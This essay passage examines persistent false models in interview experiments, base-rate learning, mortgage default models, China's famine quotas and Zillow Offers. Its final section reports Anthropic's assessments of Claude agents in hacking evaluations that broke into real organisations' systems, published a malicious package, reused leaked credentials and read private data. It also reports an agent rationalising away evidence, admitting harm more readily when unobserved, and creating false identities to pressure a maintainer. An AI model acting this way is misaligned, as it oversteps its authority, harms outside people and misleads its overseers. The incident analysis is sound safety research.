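To test whether confidence persuades, Schwardmann and van der Weele needed people whose confidence differed for reasons unrelated to ability or charm. Before the interviews, they showed each contestant a coloured ball. Contestants in the top two had a 75 per cent chance of seeing a black ball and the rest had a 25 per cent chance, so a black ball suggested a top-two rank but was sometimes misleading. Among people who had performed equally well, the colour was random.

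In the interview, the contestant said a single sentence stating his or her chance of being in the top two. The employer had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and posture, and later estimated that chance. A black ball raised the employer's estimate by 5.7 points, from which the researchers calculated that each extra point of private confidence raised it by about 0.32 points. Most of the effect remained after they controlled for the number the contestant stated, so employers seem to have responded to the contestants' manner as well.

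Together, the two results imply a small benefit. If the prospect of an interview adds 4.2 points of confidence, and each point is worth 0.32 points to the employer, self-deception gains the contestant about 1.3 points.

### Bad news that wears off

In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) asked how flattering beliefs survive feedback. Good news had a lasting effect on participants' beliefs. Bad news also changed their beliefs at first, but the change faded over time.

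Zimmermann found evidence that selective memory was responsible. Suppose a trader makes ten investments, and five gain and five lose. If he forgets two of the losses, he remembers five gains in eight and concludes that he succeeds 63 per cent of the time. He may reason perfectly from the results he remembers and still be wrong. In investment experiments, people have remembered gains better than losses, which made them too optimistic about their choices and too willing to reinvest. A good mood does not fully explain the pattern, because people in a bad mood also recall positive feedback better than negative.

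In Zimmermann's experiment, paying participants for accurate beliefs reduced motivated reasoning. That result makes it unlikely that they had simply forgotten the bad news, and suggests that people can partly correct such a bias when they have enough reason to.

### Does a false belief serve its holder?

The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel argue that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A person who believes his own exaggeration avoids the signs of lying that his manner may otherwise give away. On this view, overconfidence before an interview is useful. The experiments support two steps of the argument, since the prospect of persuading others raised confidence and higher confidence made people more persuasive. Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested other motives, such as a wish to feel less guilty about lying or to appear consistent,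 and found no evidence for them.

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett regard most false beliefs as faults or limits of a system that evolved to form true ones. They count a false belief as adaptive only if it helps its holder because of what it gets wrong. Many apparent examples fail this test. A walker who jumps away from every curved stick may hold only the true belief that it isn't worth finding out whether each one is a snake. McKay and Dennett conclude that the best candidates are positive illusions, which are mildly flattering views of one's own abilities, control and prospects.

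This claim is much weaker than the view, discussed earlier with the simulations of perception and fitness, that natural selection hides the world's structure from us. It is also compatible with the interview experiments, which concern people who moderately overestimate their own performance.

Critics point out that overconfidence can also do harm. Schwardmann and van der Weele acknowledge that it can harm both the person and society, and cite research on share trading, company takeovers and self-employment. The interviews could not measure this harm because nobody had to act on the inflated belief afterwards. Such a belief could help someone get a job running a workshop and then make him run it as badly as the overconfident head in the earlier example.

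The gains in the experiment also came at other people's expense. Each employer's four estimates had to add up to 200 per cent, and only two of the four contestants could win the €15. If all four had become equally overconfident, none would have gained an advantage. Confidence that came from a lucky ball also did not help the employers, who were paid for accurate estimates.

Training listeners to spot lies might remove the advantage. In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, and they then appeared to respond to real performance and not to confidence. However, because of a fault in the random feedback, very few contestants in these sessions received a misleading ball. The researchers therefore could not reliably separate confidence from ability, and they reported the result only for completeness.

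### Two hundred rounds of feedback

Abstract puzzles can show whether experience corrects a wrong model that has no obvious motive behind it, because people have little to gain from getting such puzzles wrong. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) used a puzzle that most people get wrong. There are 100 projects, 15 successes and 85 failures. A computer picks one at random and runs a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. The task is to say how likely the project is to be a success if the test is positive.

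On average, 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures test positive. Only 12 of the 29 positive tests therefore come from successes, so the probability of success after a positive test is 41 per cent. After a negative test, it is 4 per cent. Many people, including doctors given the medical version of the puzzle, say 80 per cent after a positive result. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because it ignores how rare successes are.

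The main experiment had 128 students in two equal groups. One group knew the number of successes and the reliability of the test, while the other knew neither and could learn only from results. In each of 200 rounds, both groups saw the test result and whether the project had really been a success. A list of all past results stayed on the screen. The students typically saw about 59 positive tests.

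In the first round, 56 per cent of the informed group neglected the base rate completely, answering 80 per cent for a positive test and 20 per cent for a negative one. Only 5 per cent gave the right answers. The group's average answer for a positive test fell from 64 per cent in the first round to 54 per cent in the last of the 200 rounds, so these students still thought, on average, that success was more likely than failure.

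The group without the facts began at 60 per cent and ended at 46, closer to the truth than the group given the facts. This difference disappears if the students who began with complete base-rate neglect are left out, so the facts did not harm everyone. Of the students given the facts, 13 per cent gave the same wrong pair of answers in round 200 as in round one.

This failure differs from a Berk–Nash equilibrium, where the learner uses all his data, because many of these students made little use of the evidence on the screen against their answer. It also differs from the case of the farmer who never tries the new crop, because the students received the same kind of feedback whatever they answered.

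### Confidence and attention

Esponda and colleagues varied the experiment to find out why. In one version, students learned after the first round if their answers were wrong, but not what the right ones were. In another, the computer added up all past results and displayed how often a positive test had meant a success. The table shows the average answers for a positive test after 200 rounds.

| Version | Students who knew the facts | Students who did not |
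|---|---|---|
| Feedback round by round | 54% | 46% |
| Told that the first answer was wrong | 43% | – |
| Running totals on the screen | 44% | 41% |
| Correct answer | 41% | 41% |

A single message telling the informed students that their answer was wrong helped them more than 200 rounds of results had without it. They were able to learn from the results but had seen no need to. After the message, even those who had at first completely neglected the base rate reached an average of 45 per cent.

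Another version let students lock in their answers at any point and ignore all later feedback, although this did not let them go home earlier. Only half of the informed students chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94 per cent of the others. Some informed students may have had good reason to stop early, since a person who understands the facts needs fewer results. But 12 informed students kept the complete base-rate error for all 200 rounds, and on average they stopped looking at feedback at round 61.

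Esponda and colleagues used a simple learning model to separate confidence from inattention. Let p₀ be a student's first answer, n the number of relevant results, and f the share of them that were successes. Let η be the student's confidence, measured as the number of results that the first answer is worth to him, and σ the fraction of results that he takes in. His new answer is then

(η × p₀ + σn × f) / (η + σn).

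For positive tests, Esponda and colleagues estimated η at only 4.2 for informed students and 2.2 for the others. An informed student who starts at 64 per cent and takes in all 59 positive results should end at about 43 per cent. He would end at 54 per cent if he took in only about three of them. For the uninformed group, the same calculation gives about seven. These figures are rough because each average combines students who learned a great deal with students who learned nothing, but they show that taking in very little of the available evidence is enough to explain the averages. The researchers concluded that confidence and inattention contributed about equally to the gap between the groups.

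People can match the observed frequencies without understanding the problem. At the end, both groups faced a new version with different figures, which this time they all knew. The students who had been given the facts from the start did better. Some of them had apparently learned why their first answer was wrong, whereas the other group had learned a number that no longer applied. Some students in both groups still neglected base rates.

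In a second setting, students cast a vote that mattered only in certain cases. Anyone who considered just those cases would find that one option was always best, but students who overlooked this saw the vote as a question of how much risk to take. Again, fewer students ended up choosing correctly when they had the facts than when they did not. When Esponda and colleagues described the options in a more complicated way, students were less confident and did equally well in the long run with or without the facts. The researchers suggest that people correct a mistake more readily when a problem feels hard, because they suspect from the start that they may be wrong.

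### What a mistake costs in the laboratory

Small rewards make some of these errors almost free. Under the payment scheme in the interview experiment, a false statement matters only if the computer's random figure falls between the stated probability and the true one. If the two differ by d, this happens with probability d, and the average loss in the chance of winning is then d/2. The expected cost is therefore

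prize × d²/2,

provided that the computer is equally likely to draw any probability. With a prize of €3, an exaggeration of 4.2 points costs about a quarter of a cent. The participants stood to gain €15 from persuading an employer, so the experiment shows that people adopt flattering beliefs when these are cheap and possibly useful. It cannot show that they would do so if a false belief might cost them their savings.

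Esponda and colleagues used a similar scheme with a $25 prize. After a positive test, answering 80 per cent instead of 41 costs a student about $1.90 on average, and answering 54 costs about 20 cents. A student who moved from 80 to 54 therefore avoided most of the loss while still being wrong about which outcome was more likely. The loss grows with the square of the error, as it does for the nearly accurate controllers described earlier, so people have little reason to correct the last part of an error.

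Higher stakes may not help with every kind of mistake. Zimmermann's participants became less biased when accuracy paid more, but their mistaken belief was a flattering one. A student who is sure of the wrong answer to a puzzle has no reason to check it, however large the prize, because he already expects to win. Experiments that compare real with imaginary rewards often find little difference in behaviour, although many use tasks that demand little thought.

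In other respects, learning is easier in the laboratory. The students got prompt, accurate feedback about a world that did not change, and they risked nothing to get it. Errors that survive these conditions may well survive outside the laboratory, and Esponda and colleagues cite a case where people's livelihoods were at stake. Seaweed farmers in Indonesia persistently failed to choose the best pod size for planting. They had plenty of evidence from their own harvests, but they never examined it in a way that would have shown them that pod size mattered.

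## Observation of institutions

Governments and companies act on their models when lives and livelihoods depend on the result, and other people respond to what they do. Neither the artificial planners nor the students in the earlier experiments faced a world like that. But researchers cannot rerun a famine or a housing crash with a planner who has a better model, so they have to reconstruct what the planner believed and try to rule out other explanations.

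### Mortgages that lenders sold on

An American lender can keep a mortgage and collect the payments, or it can sell the mortgage to investors, who pool thousands of them and issue securities backed by the pool. This is called securitisation. The securitised share of new subprime mortgages, which go to people with weak credit records, rose from about 30 per cent in 1997 to almost 85 per cent in 2006. Investors and rating agencies judged these loans with statistical models that predicted defaults from recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value.

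Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, examined how the growth of loan sales affected models that predict default. They distinguish hard information, which a lender can document, from soft information, which it cannot. A loan officer may suspect, for example, that a borrower will soon lose his job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Soft information takes time to gather. A lender that expects to keep the loan has a reason to gather it, but one that expects to sell the loan has little reason to, because investors pay only for what they can verify.

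Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting and the other twenty have a 50 per cent chance, and a lender can tell the two groups apart by interviewing them. A lender that keeps its loans rejects the riskier twenty, and 4 of its 80 borrowers default. A statistical model fitted to these loans will predict a default rate of 5 per cent for that score. When the lender starts selling its loans, it stops interviewing and lends to all 100 applicants, and 14 of them default. The credit scores are as accurate as before, but the model predicts only 5 defaults, about a third of the actual number.

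To test this, Rajan and colleagues used a database that covered more than 90 per cent of securitised subprime loans. They fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 per cent of subprime loans on average. They then used the model to predict which loans made from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults for each of those years, and its error grew as securitisation spread. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 per cent defaulted, but the model had predicted about 6.1 per cent.

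The errors were largest where soft information should matter most, among borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits. From 2003 they were also larger for borrowers without full documentation of their income and assets. Changes in interest rates fit the same explanation. The credit score and the relative size of the loan explained about 3 per cent of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent by 2006, as if lenders had stopped adjusting rates for anything else they knew.

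Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to the early low-documentation loans and used it to predict defaults on those made in 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero, so the model did not fail merely because it was a year or two old.

The data have two weaknesses. First, the database contains only loans that lenders had sold, even for 1997. This can fit the theory, because lenders in those years could not be sure which loans investors would buy and so had a reason to check them all. Second, the database doesn't show what share of its loans each lender sold. The study therefore compares different years, and much else changed over that period.

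### House prices and the crash

A rival explanation is that house prices fell. A borrower who can't keep up the payments can usually sell the house and repay the loan, but not if the house is worth less than the debt. Palmer (2015), in *Why Did So Many Subprime Borrowers Default During the Crisis*, notes that subprime loans made in 2006 and 2007 were roughly three times as likely to default within three years as those made in 2003 and 2004. He attributes a large part of the increase to falling prices.

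Falling house prices cannot explain the earliest errors, because the model underpredicted defaults even on loans made up to 2004. The national price index first fell below its level of two years earlier in August 2007, when those loans were already more than two years old. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all the earlier loans. They then added the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows how much each version underpredicted defaults, in percentage points.

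| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted each year | Refitted model with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

For 2006, refitting the model removes about 10 points of the error and accounting for house prices removes another 9, which leaves 6. If the theory is right, those 6 points understate the effect of careless lending, because the data used for refitting already included several years of it. But a state average can hide a much steeper fall in one city, so prices may also account for some of the 6 points. Rajan and colleagues accept that falling prices and the growth of loan sales may have made each other's effects worse.

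The spread of interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score shrank, and it shrank most at low scores. This counts against the idea that selling loans had given lenders cheaper funds and so led them to take on riskier borrowers knowingly. Lenders doing that should have charged riskier borrowers more, which would have widened the spread.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020) raised a more serious challenge in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*. They studied millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders kept. Models that predict default also made large errors after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock think these models are unstable because the link between what a lender records and what later happens to the borrower keeps changing. For example, the same credit score may indicate a different level of risk in a boom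 than in a slump.

Kiefer and Mayock's finding shows that a model of loan default can fail without securitisation, but it does not show that securitisation was harmless before 2008, or explain by itself why the early errors were concentrated among borrowers with few documents. The two studies do conflict on the value of older data. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer run of past data may make a model worse, because it mixes periods in which lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of economic conditions generally made the standard statistical model more stable, although it hardly helped a machine learning method called a random forest. Old data can help if booms and slumps recur, but they give no warning of a change in lenders' behaviour that has never happened before.

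### Grain quotas from past harvests

China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. Historians broadly agree that food production fell in 1959 and that the state then collected too much of what was left. This collection, called procurement, supplied the cities, exports and the state's reserves.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that these two facts are not enough to explain the deaths. They estimate that the 1959 harvest left the countryside with 2,329 calories per person per day after procurement, almost three times the 804 calories needed to prevent mass deaths. They chose assumptions that would understate the food supply. For so many people to die when the average was that high, some places must have had far less food than others.

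In a sample of 19 provinces that held 77 per cent of the population, Meng and colleagues found that more people died where farms produced more food per head. They found this pattern only in the famine years.

Their explanation is that the plan was inflexible. The government meant to leave farm workers enough food to be productive and to take the rest, so it took a larger share from richer regions. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past production, and poor communications and political tensions kept it from revising the quota after a bad harvest.

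Suppose the government expects one province to harvest 400 kilograms of grain per head and another to harvest 240, and wants to leave each with 200. It sets quotas of 200 and 40. Both harvests come in 15 per cent below expectations, at 340 and 204. After collection, the richer province has 140 kilograms per head and the poorer one has 164. If the government had instead taken the planned shares of the actual harvests, one half and one sixth, both would have kept 170.

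To test the idea, Meng and colleagues estimated each province's target from its past production and growth, then subtracted the actual harvest. Over the 1950s and 1960s, death rates were higher where this gap was larger, even after the researchers accounted for how intensely each province had pursued the Great Leap Forward, the government's campaign of rapid industrialisation and collective farming. They roughly estimate that the rigid quotas explain 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. This estimate depends on how closely their reconstructed targets match the ones officials used.

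Rigidity alone does not seem to explain the national figures. Production per head fell by about 15 per cent in 1959. If the state had collected the same amount per head as the year before, its share of the harvest would have risen by about 18 per cent. Its share rose by around 28 per cent, so it must have collected more grain from a smaller harvest. Targets that assumed continued growth would have had this effect, and so would exaggerated harvest reports.

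### Late reports and false reports

Local leaders often exaggerated their harvests during the Great Leap Forward, and the central government blamed them for misleading it. A planner who receives false information has a different problem from one who lacks information, and the remedy for a lack of information can make false reporting worse.

In the richer province of the example, an honest leader would report a harvest of 340 kilograms per head. If the report arrives too late to change the quota of 200, his province keeps 140. A government could prevent this by letting quotas follow the latest reports. But if a more ambitious leader reports 450 for the same harvest, the state takes 250 under the flexible system and his province keeps only 90, less than under the rigid one. Flexible quotas save lives only if reports are roughly true, and a government that rewards high figures gives its officials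 a reason to falsify them, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

Meng and colleagues checked whether false statistics had produced their result. They reconstructed each harvest from the weather, the suitability of the land and figures on population and land area, which officials had less reason to distort, and the pattern remained. They also found in the 1990 census that counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer surviving people born around the time of the famine. These checks make it unlikely that inflated figures produced the pattern, but they don't rule out that inflated figures did harm. A leader who exaggerated the 1958 harvest, for example, may also have raised his province's target for 1959.

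The best figure for the role of local politics comes from a 2011 study by Kung and Chen, which Meng and colleagues cite. It found that politically radical provinces gave up more grain and that this explains about 16 per cent of the deaths. This figure does not measure false reporting, because a zealous leader could hand over too much grain without lying about the harvest. The government's own account is even weaker evidence. After the famine, it ran campaigns to persuade peasants that bad weather and corrupt officials were to blame, so it had a motive to claim that it had been deceived.

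Even with prompt and honest reports, a planner might have taken too much food. Other researchers point to the government's preference for feeding the cities and its determination to meet export targets. To the extent that these priorities explain the deaths, the fault lay in the government's goals rather than its beliefs.

### Zillow's price forecasts

The American property website Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers for about three and a half years. It made homeowners quick cash offers, renovated the houses it bought if necessary, and resold them. Zillow hoped to earn money as a dealer does, without betting on the direction of the market, but to do so it had to predict what each house would sell for three to six months later.

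On 2 November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced in its quarterly results that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on houses it had yet to take over. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

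On a call with investors the same day, he said that Zillow had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on its houses (Zillow, 2021). Instead, it had made 5.76 per cent in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth. Its forecasts had sometimes been too low and sometimes too high, by much more than its tests had suggested was possible.

Slow sales made each error more costly. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The company could not find enough workers to renovate the houses, and the longer it held one, the more its price could change. Zillow first attributed its pause in purchases to the labour shortage, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) concluded that the real problem was overpaying in an overheated market.

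The $304 million itself depended on Zillow's forecast of what the houses would sell for, which seems to have been too pessimistic. According to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022), the company later sold its houses faster than expected and at much smaller losses, averaging about $25,000 a house before interest.

### Forecasts, sellers and strategy

Most outside accounts blame Zillow's losses on the prices it paid for houses. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), a business-school case, attributes roughly $500 million of losses to overpriced houses. Zillow may have overpaid because it misjudged the market as a whole, or because it bought the wrong houses from sellers who knew them better.

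Suppose Zillow's model values two houses at $400,000 each, and Zillow offers that amount for both. One has a damp basement and is worth $380,000, and the other has a good view and is worth $420,000. The model is right on average, but the owner of the second house rejects the offer, so Zillow buys only the first and loses $20,000. The effect resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the sellers select the overestimates by accepting only the offers that are too high.

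*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) described this danger before Zillow closed the business. A company has to make offers quickly to attract sellers, which leaves it less time to learn about the house. *iBuyer vs Agent* (Zhang, Lu and Gui) makes a similar argument using a theoretical model in which the buyer has to rely on what the seller reports. Neither paper measures how much of Zillow's loss came from this problem, since the first uses data that end in 2018 and the second is about such companies in general.

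Zillow's own figures are evidence against better-informed sellers being the main cause of its losses. Such sellers would make a company overpay whether the market was good or bad, but Zillow made an unexpectedly large profit on its houses in the spring and a loss in the autumn. That swing suggests Zillow misjudged the market as a whole. Better-informed sellers may still have cost the company a steady amount, which the swing would hide.

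Barton said that Zillow could have blamed the loss on freak events, adjusted its models and carried on. It closed the home-buying business because the business could become consistently profitable only at a much larger size, which would require more capital and turn the same percentage error into a bigger loss. Zillow had also bought from only about 10 per cent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer.

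The accounts support him on this point. The part of the company that contained Zillow Offers lost about $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020 and about $118 million in the first half of 2021, even though its houses did well in that year's second quarter. Better forecasts would have prevented much of the loss in the autumn, but the business was already unprofitable before then.

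### How long the errors lasted

The three errors took very different lengths of time to discover. For each case, the table gives the best fit among the five routes by which a model can come to differ from the world.

| Case | Main route to the error | Time before a correction | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage models | Use of the models changed how lenders chose borrowers | About four years, from the end of 2003 to November 2007 | Widespread defaults and a collapse in the price of mortgage securities |
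| Grain quotas | The harvest fell after the government had set its targets | More than half a year, from autumn 1959 to summer 1960 | Mass deaths |
| Zillow's forecasts | House prices moved after the company had bought | Up to four months, from July to early November 2021 | Quarterly revaluation of its houses |

Each case also involves a second route to failure. Falling house prices changed the conditions the mortgage models described. In China, government policies helped cause the poor harvest by moving labour out of farming and weakening the incentive to work. Sellers selected for some of Zillow's errors by accepting offers that were too high.

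The mortgage error lasted longest partly because a loan takes time to go bad. Rajan and colleagues counted defaults over two years, so the record for loans made in 2001 was complete by the end of 2003. Anyone who compared that record with an older model's predictions could have seen the first errors then. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documents by about 60 per cent in November 2007. Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relation between the size of the model's errors in a pool of loans and the protection agencies required for that pool's safest securities, which suggests that the agencies had not foreseen the problem.

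In two of the cases, some people knew about the problem long before the planner acted. Lenders knew they had stopped asking questions, and Chinese villagers knew their grain stores were running out. Zillow could have learned about a damp basement from the owner, but nobody could have told it where house prices would go next.

The Chinese government eventually reduced its share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965, while keeping much the same procurement system. This correction did not depend on better forecasts. Production per head later fell by 5 to 10 per cent on several occasions without causing a famine. The government also abandoned its most extreme farm policies and began importing grain, so the smaller share does not fully explain why famine did not return. Still, leaving more grain in the villages allows a planner to make a larger forecasting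 error without causing a famine.

### Missing comparisons

These cases cannot show how often a wrong model ruins a plan, because people investigate models that have failed. Three disasters might come from ten plans or ten thousand. The same methods also often worked. The loan-default model predicted well for loans made in 1999 and 2000, and China set its quotas in a similar way in years without famine.

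None of the cases has a controlled comparison. For the mortgages, that would require forbidding a random selection of lenders to sell their loans. Rajan and colleagues came closest by comparing borrowers with and without full documents, but their comparison is valid only if a bad economy affects both groups equally. In China, every province in the sample was under the same system, so none shows what flexible quotas would have done. The Zillow case covers a single company, and much of the evidence comes from managers who may have preferred to blame an unpredictable market rather than their own buying.

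Observers also notice an error more readily when it costs money. In the spring of 2021, Zillow's results were almost 4 percentage points above its target range, and in the autumn it expected them to be 3 to 5 points below. The two misses were about the same size, but RealTrends (2021) described the company's call with investors about the spring results as rosy.

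## Incident reports on AI agents that misjudged their surroundings

The developer of an AI agent can rerun a failure because the software records what the agent saw, did and wrote down as its reasoning. The developer can restart the agent from any point in the record, change one piece of evidence and see whether it acts differently. In the summer of 2026 the American company Anthropic had reason to try this, because its agents had broken into real organisations' computers during tests that the company thought had no connection to the internet.

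### Three agents and a live connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, gives the first account. The agents were versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, with tools that let them run commands on a computer. Each agent had a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill in which the player breaks into a fictional company's machine to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where an agent could search.

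Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three agents, had trouble with its intended target, a fictional company, and came across a real company with the same name. In four runs it got into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

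Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, expecting a fictional company to install it. Early in the run it wrote that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the computers' date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside computers. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter more of that company's systems.

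The last of the three was an unreleased test model, which this report calls the research agent. After losing contact with its target, it searched for alternatives and broke into a real company's system, which it thought was part of the exercise. It later noticed that the system was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the system was real and stopped.

Anthropic judged in July that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which agents do not act as their developers intend. The agents had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its most recent agent was the one that stopped.

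### What Anthropic took back

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It still blamed a faulty set-up for the live connection and still found no sign that any agent had pursued a goal beyond its exercise. But it no longer accepted that the agents had attacked real targets simply because they believed the targets were simulated. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

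Anthropic replaced the July explanation with one that named two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning is reading evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the agent is doing. Recklessness is persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic considered both to be more serious instances of behaviour it had seen before.

The assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The July search had covered about 141,000 records but missed some in which the agent had internet access. After finding the new case in August, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to give up, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working. After further attempts also failed,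 it got into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

### Changing the evidence and running it again

If a false belief leads an agent to attack, correcting the belief should stop the attack. Anthropic tested this by cutting off the record of an agent's run near an important decision, editing it, and having the agent continue from there many times. Another language model judged what the agent did. The table shows how often the agents went on with the attack. The figures can't be compared between agents, because their replays started from different kinds of decision and some ran longer.

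| Agent | Change to the record | Replays in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Flat statement that the internet was real | 0% by the original route |
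| Research agent | None | 94.5% |
| Research agent | Real company's name made fictional | 100% |
| Research agent | Its own reasoning made to start by saying the target was real | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already correctly identified the company as real, so more proof made no difference. Its mistake was about permission. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask whether it had authority to enter the system, 75 per cent of its answers were yes. When asked who had given that authority, and whether it covered a real company's live system, all its answers acknowledged that it had none. The notice forbidding access also worked fairly well, and nearly all the replays that continued after it only read information.

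Mythos 5 responded differently. When it saw signs of a real internet, it wrote that its target might be real more often, in 88 per cent of replays instead of about 11, but it acted as before. In one replay it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless. It gave up its route only when the record was edited to include an explicit statement that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

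The research agent's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, turned out to be unusual. In replays that started when it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94 per cent chance within 500. But if whatever kept it going at first also kept it going later, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

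### Mistake, convenience or indifference

An agent makes an honest mistake if it would read the evidence the same way whatever it stood to gain, and would stop if it learned the truth. It reaches a convenient conclusion if it reads the evidence in a way that lets it finish the task, just as participants in the interview experiments became more sure of themselves when confidence could earn them money. It is indifferent if it would act the same way whatever the truth was. Any of these agents might write "this is a simulation", so that sentence alone does not show which kind of agent wrote it.

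Honest error is a more plausible explanation here than the September assessment might suggest. The agents had been told that they were in a simulation, and in many of their training exercises that was true. Suppose an agent thinks a simulation is 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, then sees something 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should still favour a simulation by ten to one. More evidence of the same sort might not help much, because a faithful copy of the internet would reproduce many realistic details at once.

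In one of its main comparisons, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run on its own, and they judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement for only about 1 per cent of its actions. For the research agent, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent during the period when it was examining the question. Two differences weaken this comparison. The fresh copies saw the results without the preceding record, which included the instruction that the internet was unavailable. They were also answering a direct question, whereas the original agents had to raise the matter themselves. Some of the gap may therefore come from the original agents' reasonable trust in their instructions.

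Other results are harder to explain as honest error. An honest estimate should not depend on who will read it, but Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when told that the operators would not see them, and in 13 per cent otherwise. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after admitting some chance of harm, the model stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent of cases. In 56 per cent, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2 per cent or less, although it had received no new information about the target.

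Even a sincere estimate of a 5 per cent chance that the internet was real would not have justified going on. Suppose solving the exercise is worth 1 point and attacking a real organisation loses 100. The expected value of proceeding is 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4. An agent that cares about the harm has to consider how likely it is, even when a simulation is the more probable explanation. Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests to find out whether the internet was real. On five occasions it set the question aside because its next step would work either way, though none of those five steps was itself harmful.

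The pressure to finish also seems to have mattered. Anthropic replayed the research agent's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The agent gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it found its target gone, and within ten turns in 40 per cent of those that started when it was debating whether the internet was real. Without the option to quit, the original agent had to find another target, and concluding that the internet was simulated gave it thousands to choose from.

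A training comparison gives some further support for this reading. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with another version that started from the same partly trained model but got more exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks that reward an agent for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the released version's reasoning averaged about 4.1 and the other's about 2.8. Another language model assigned the scores, the scenarios were simulated, and Anthropic did not find a single cause for the bias.

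On this evidence, Opus 4.7 came closest to an honest mistake, though a careless one, since it questioned its authority in only 1.5 per cent of replays. The research agent was more careful about the facts but reached a convenient conclusion. Mythos 5 also reached a convenient conclusion, and it behaved almost indifferently as long as there was any room for doubt.

### When the date was right

A separate incident makes it less likely that the calendar date did much to mislead Mythos 5. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran the agent on another capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the live connection was deliberate this time. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious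 run, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created false identities to pressure the person in charge. He refused, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

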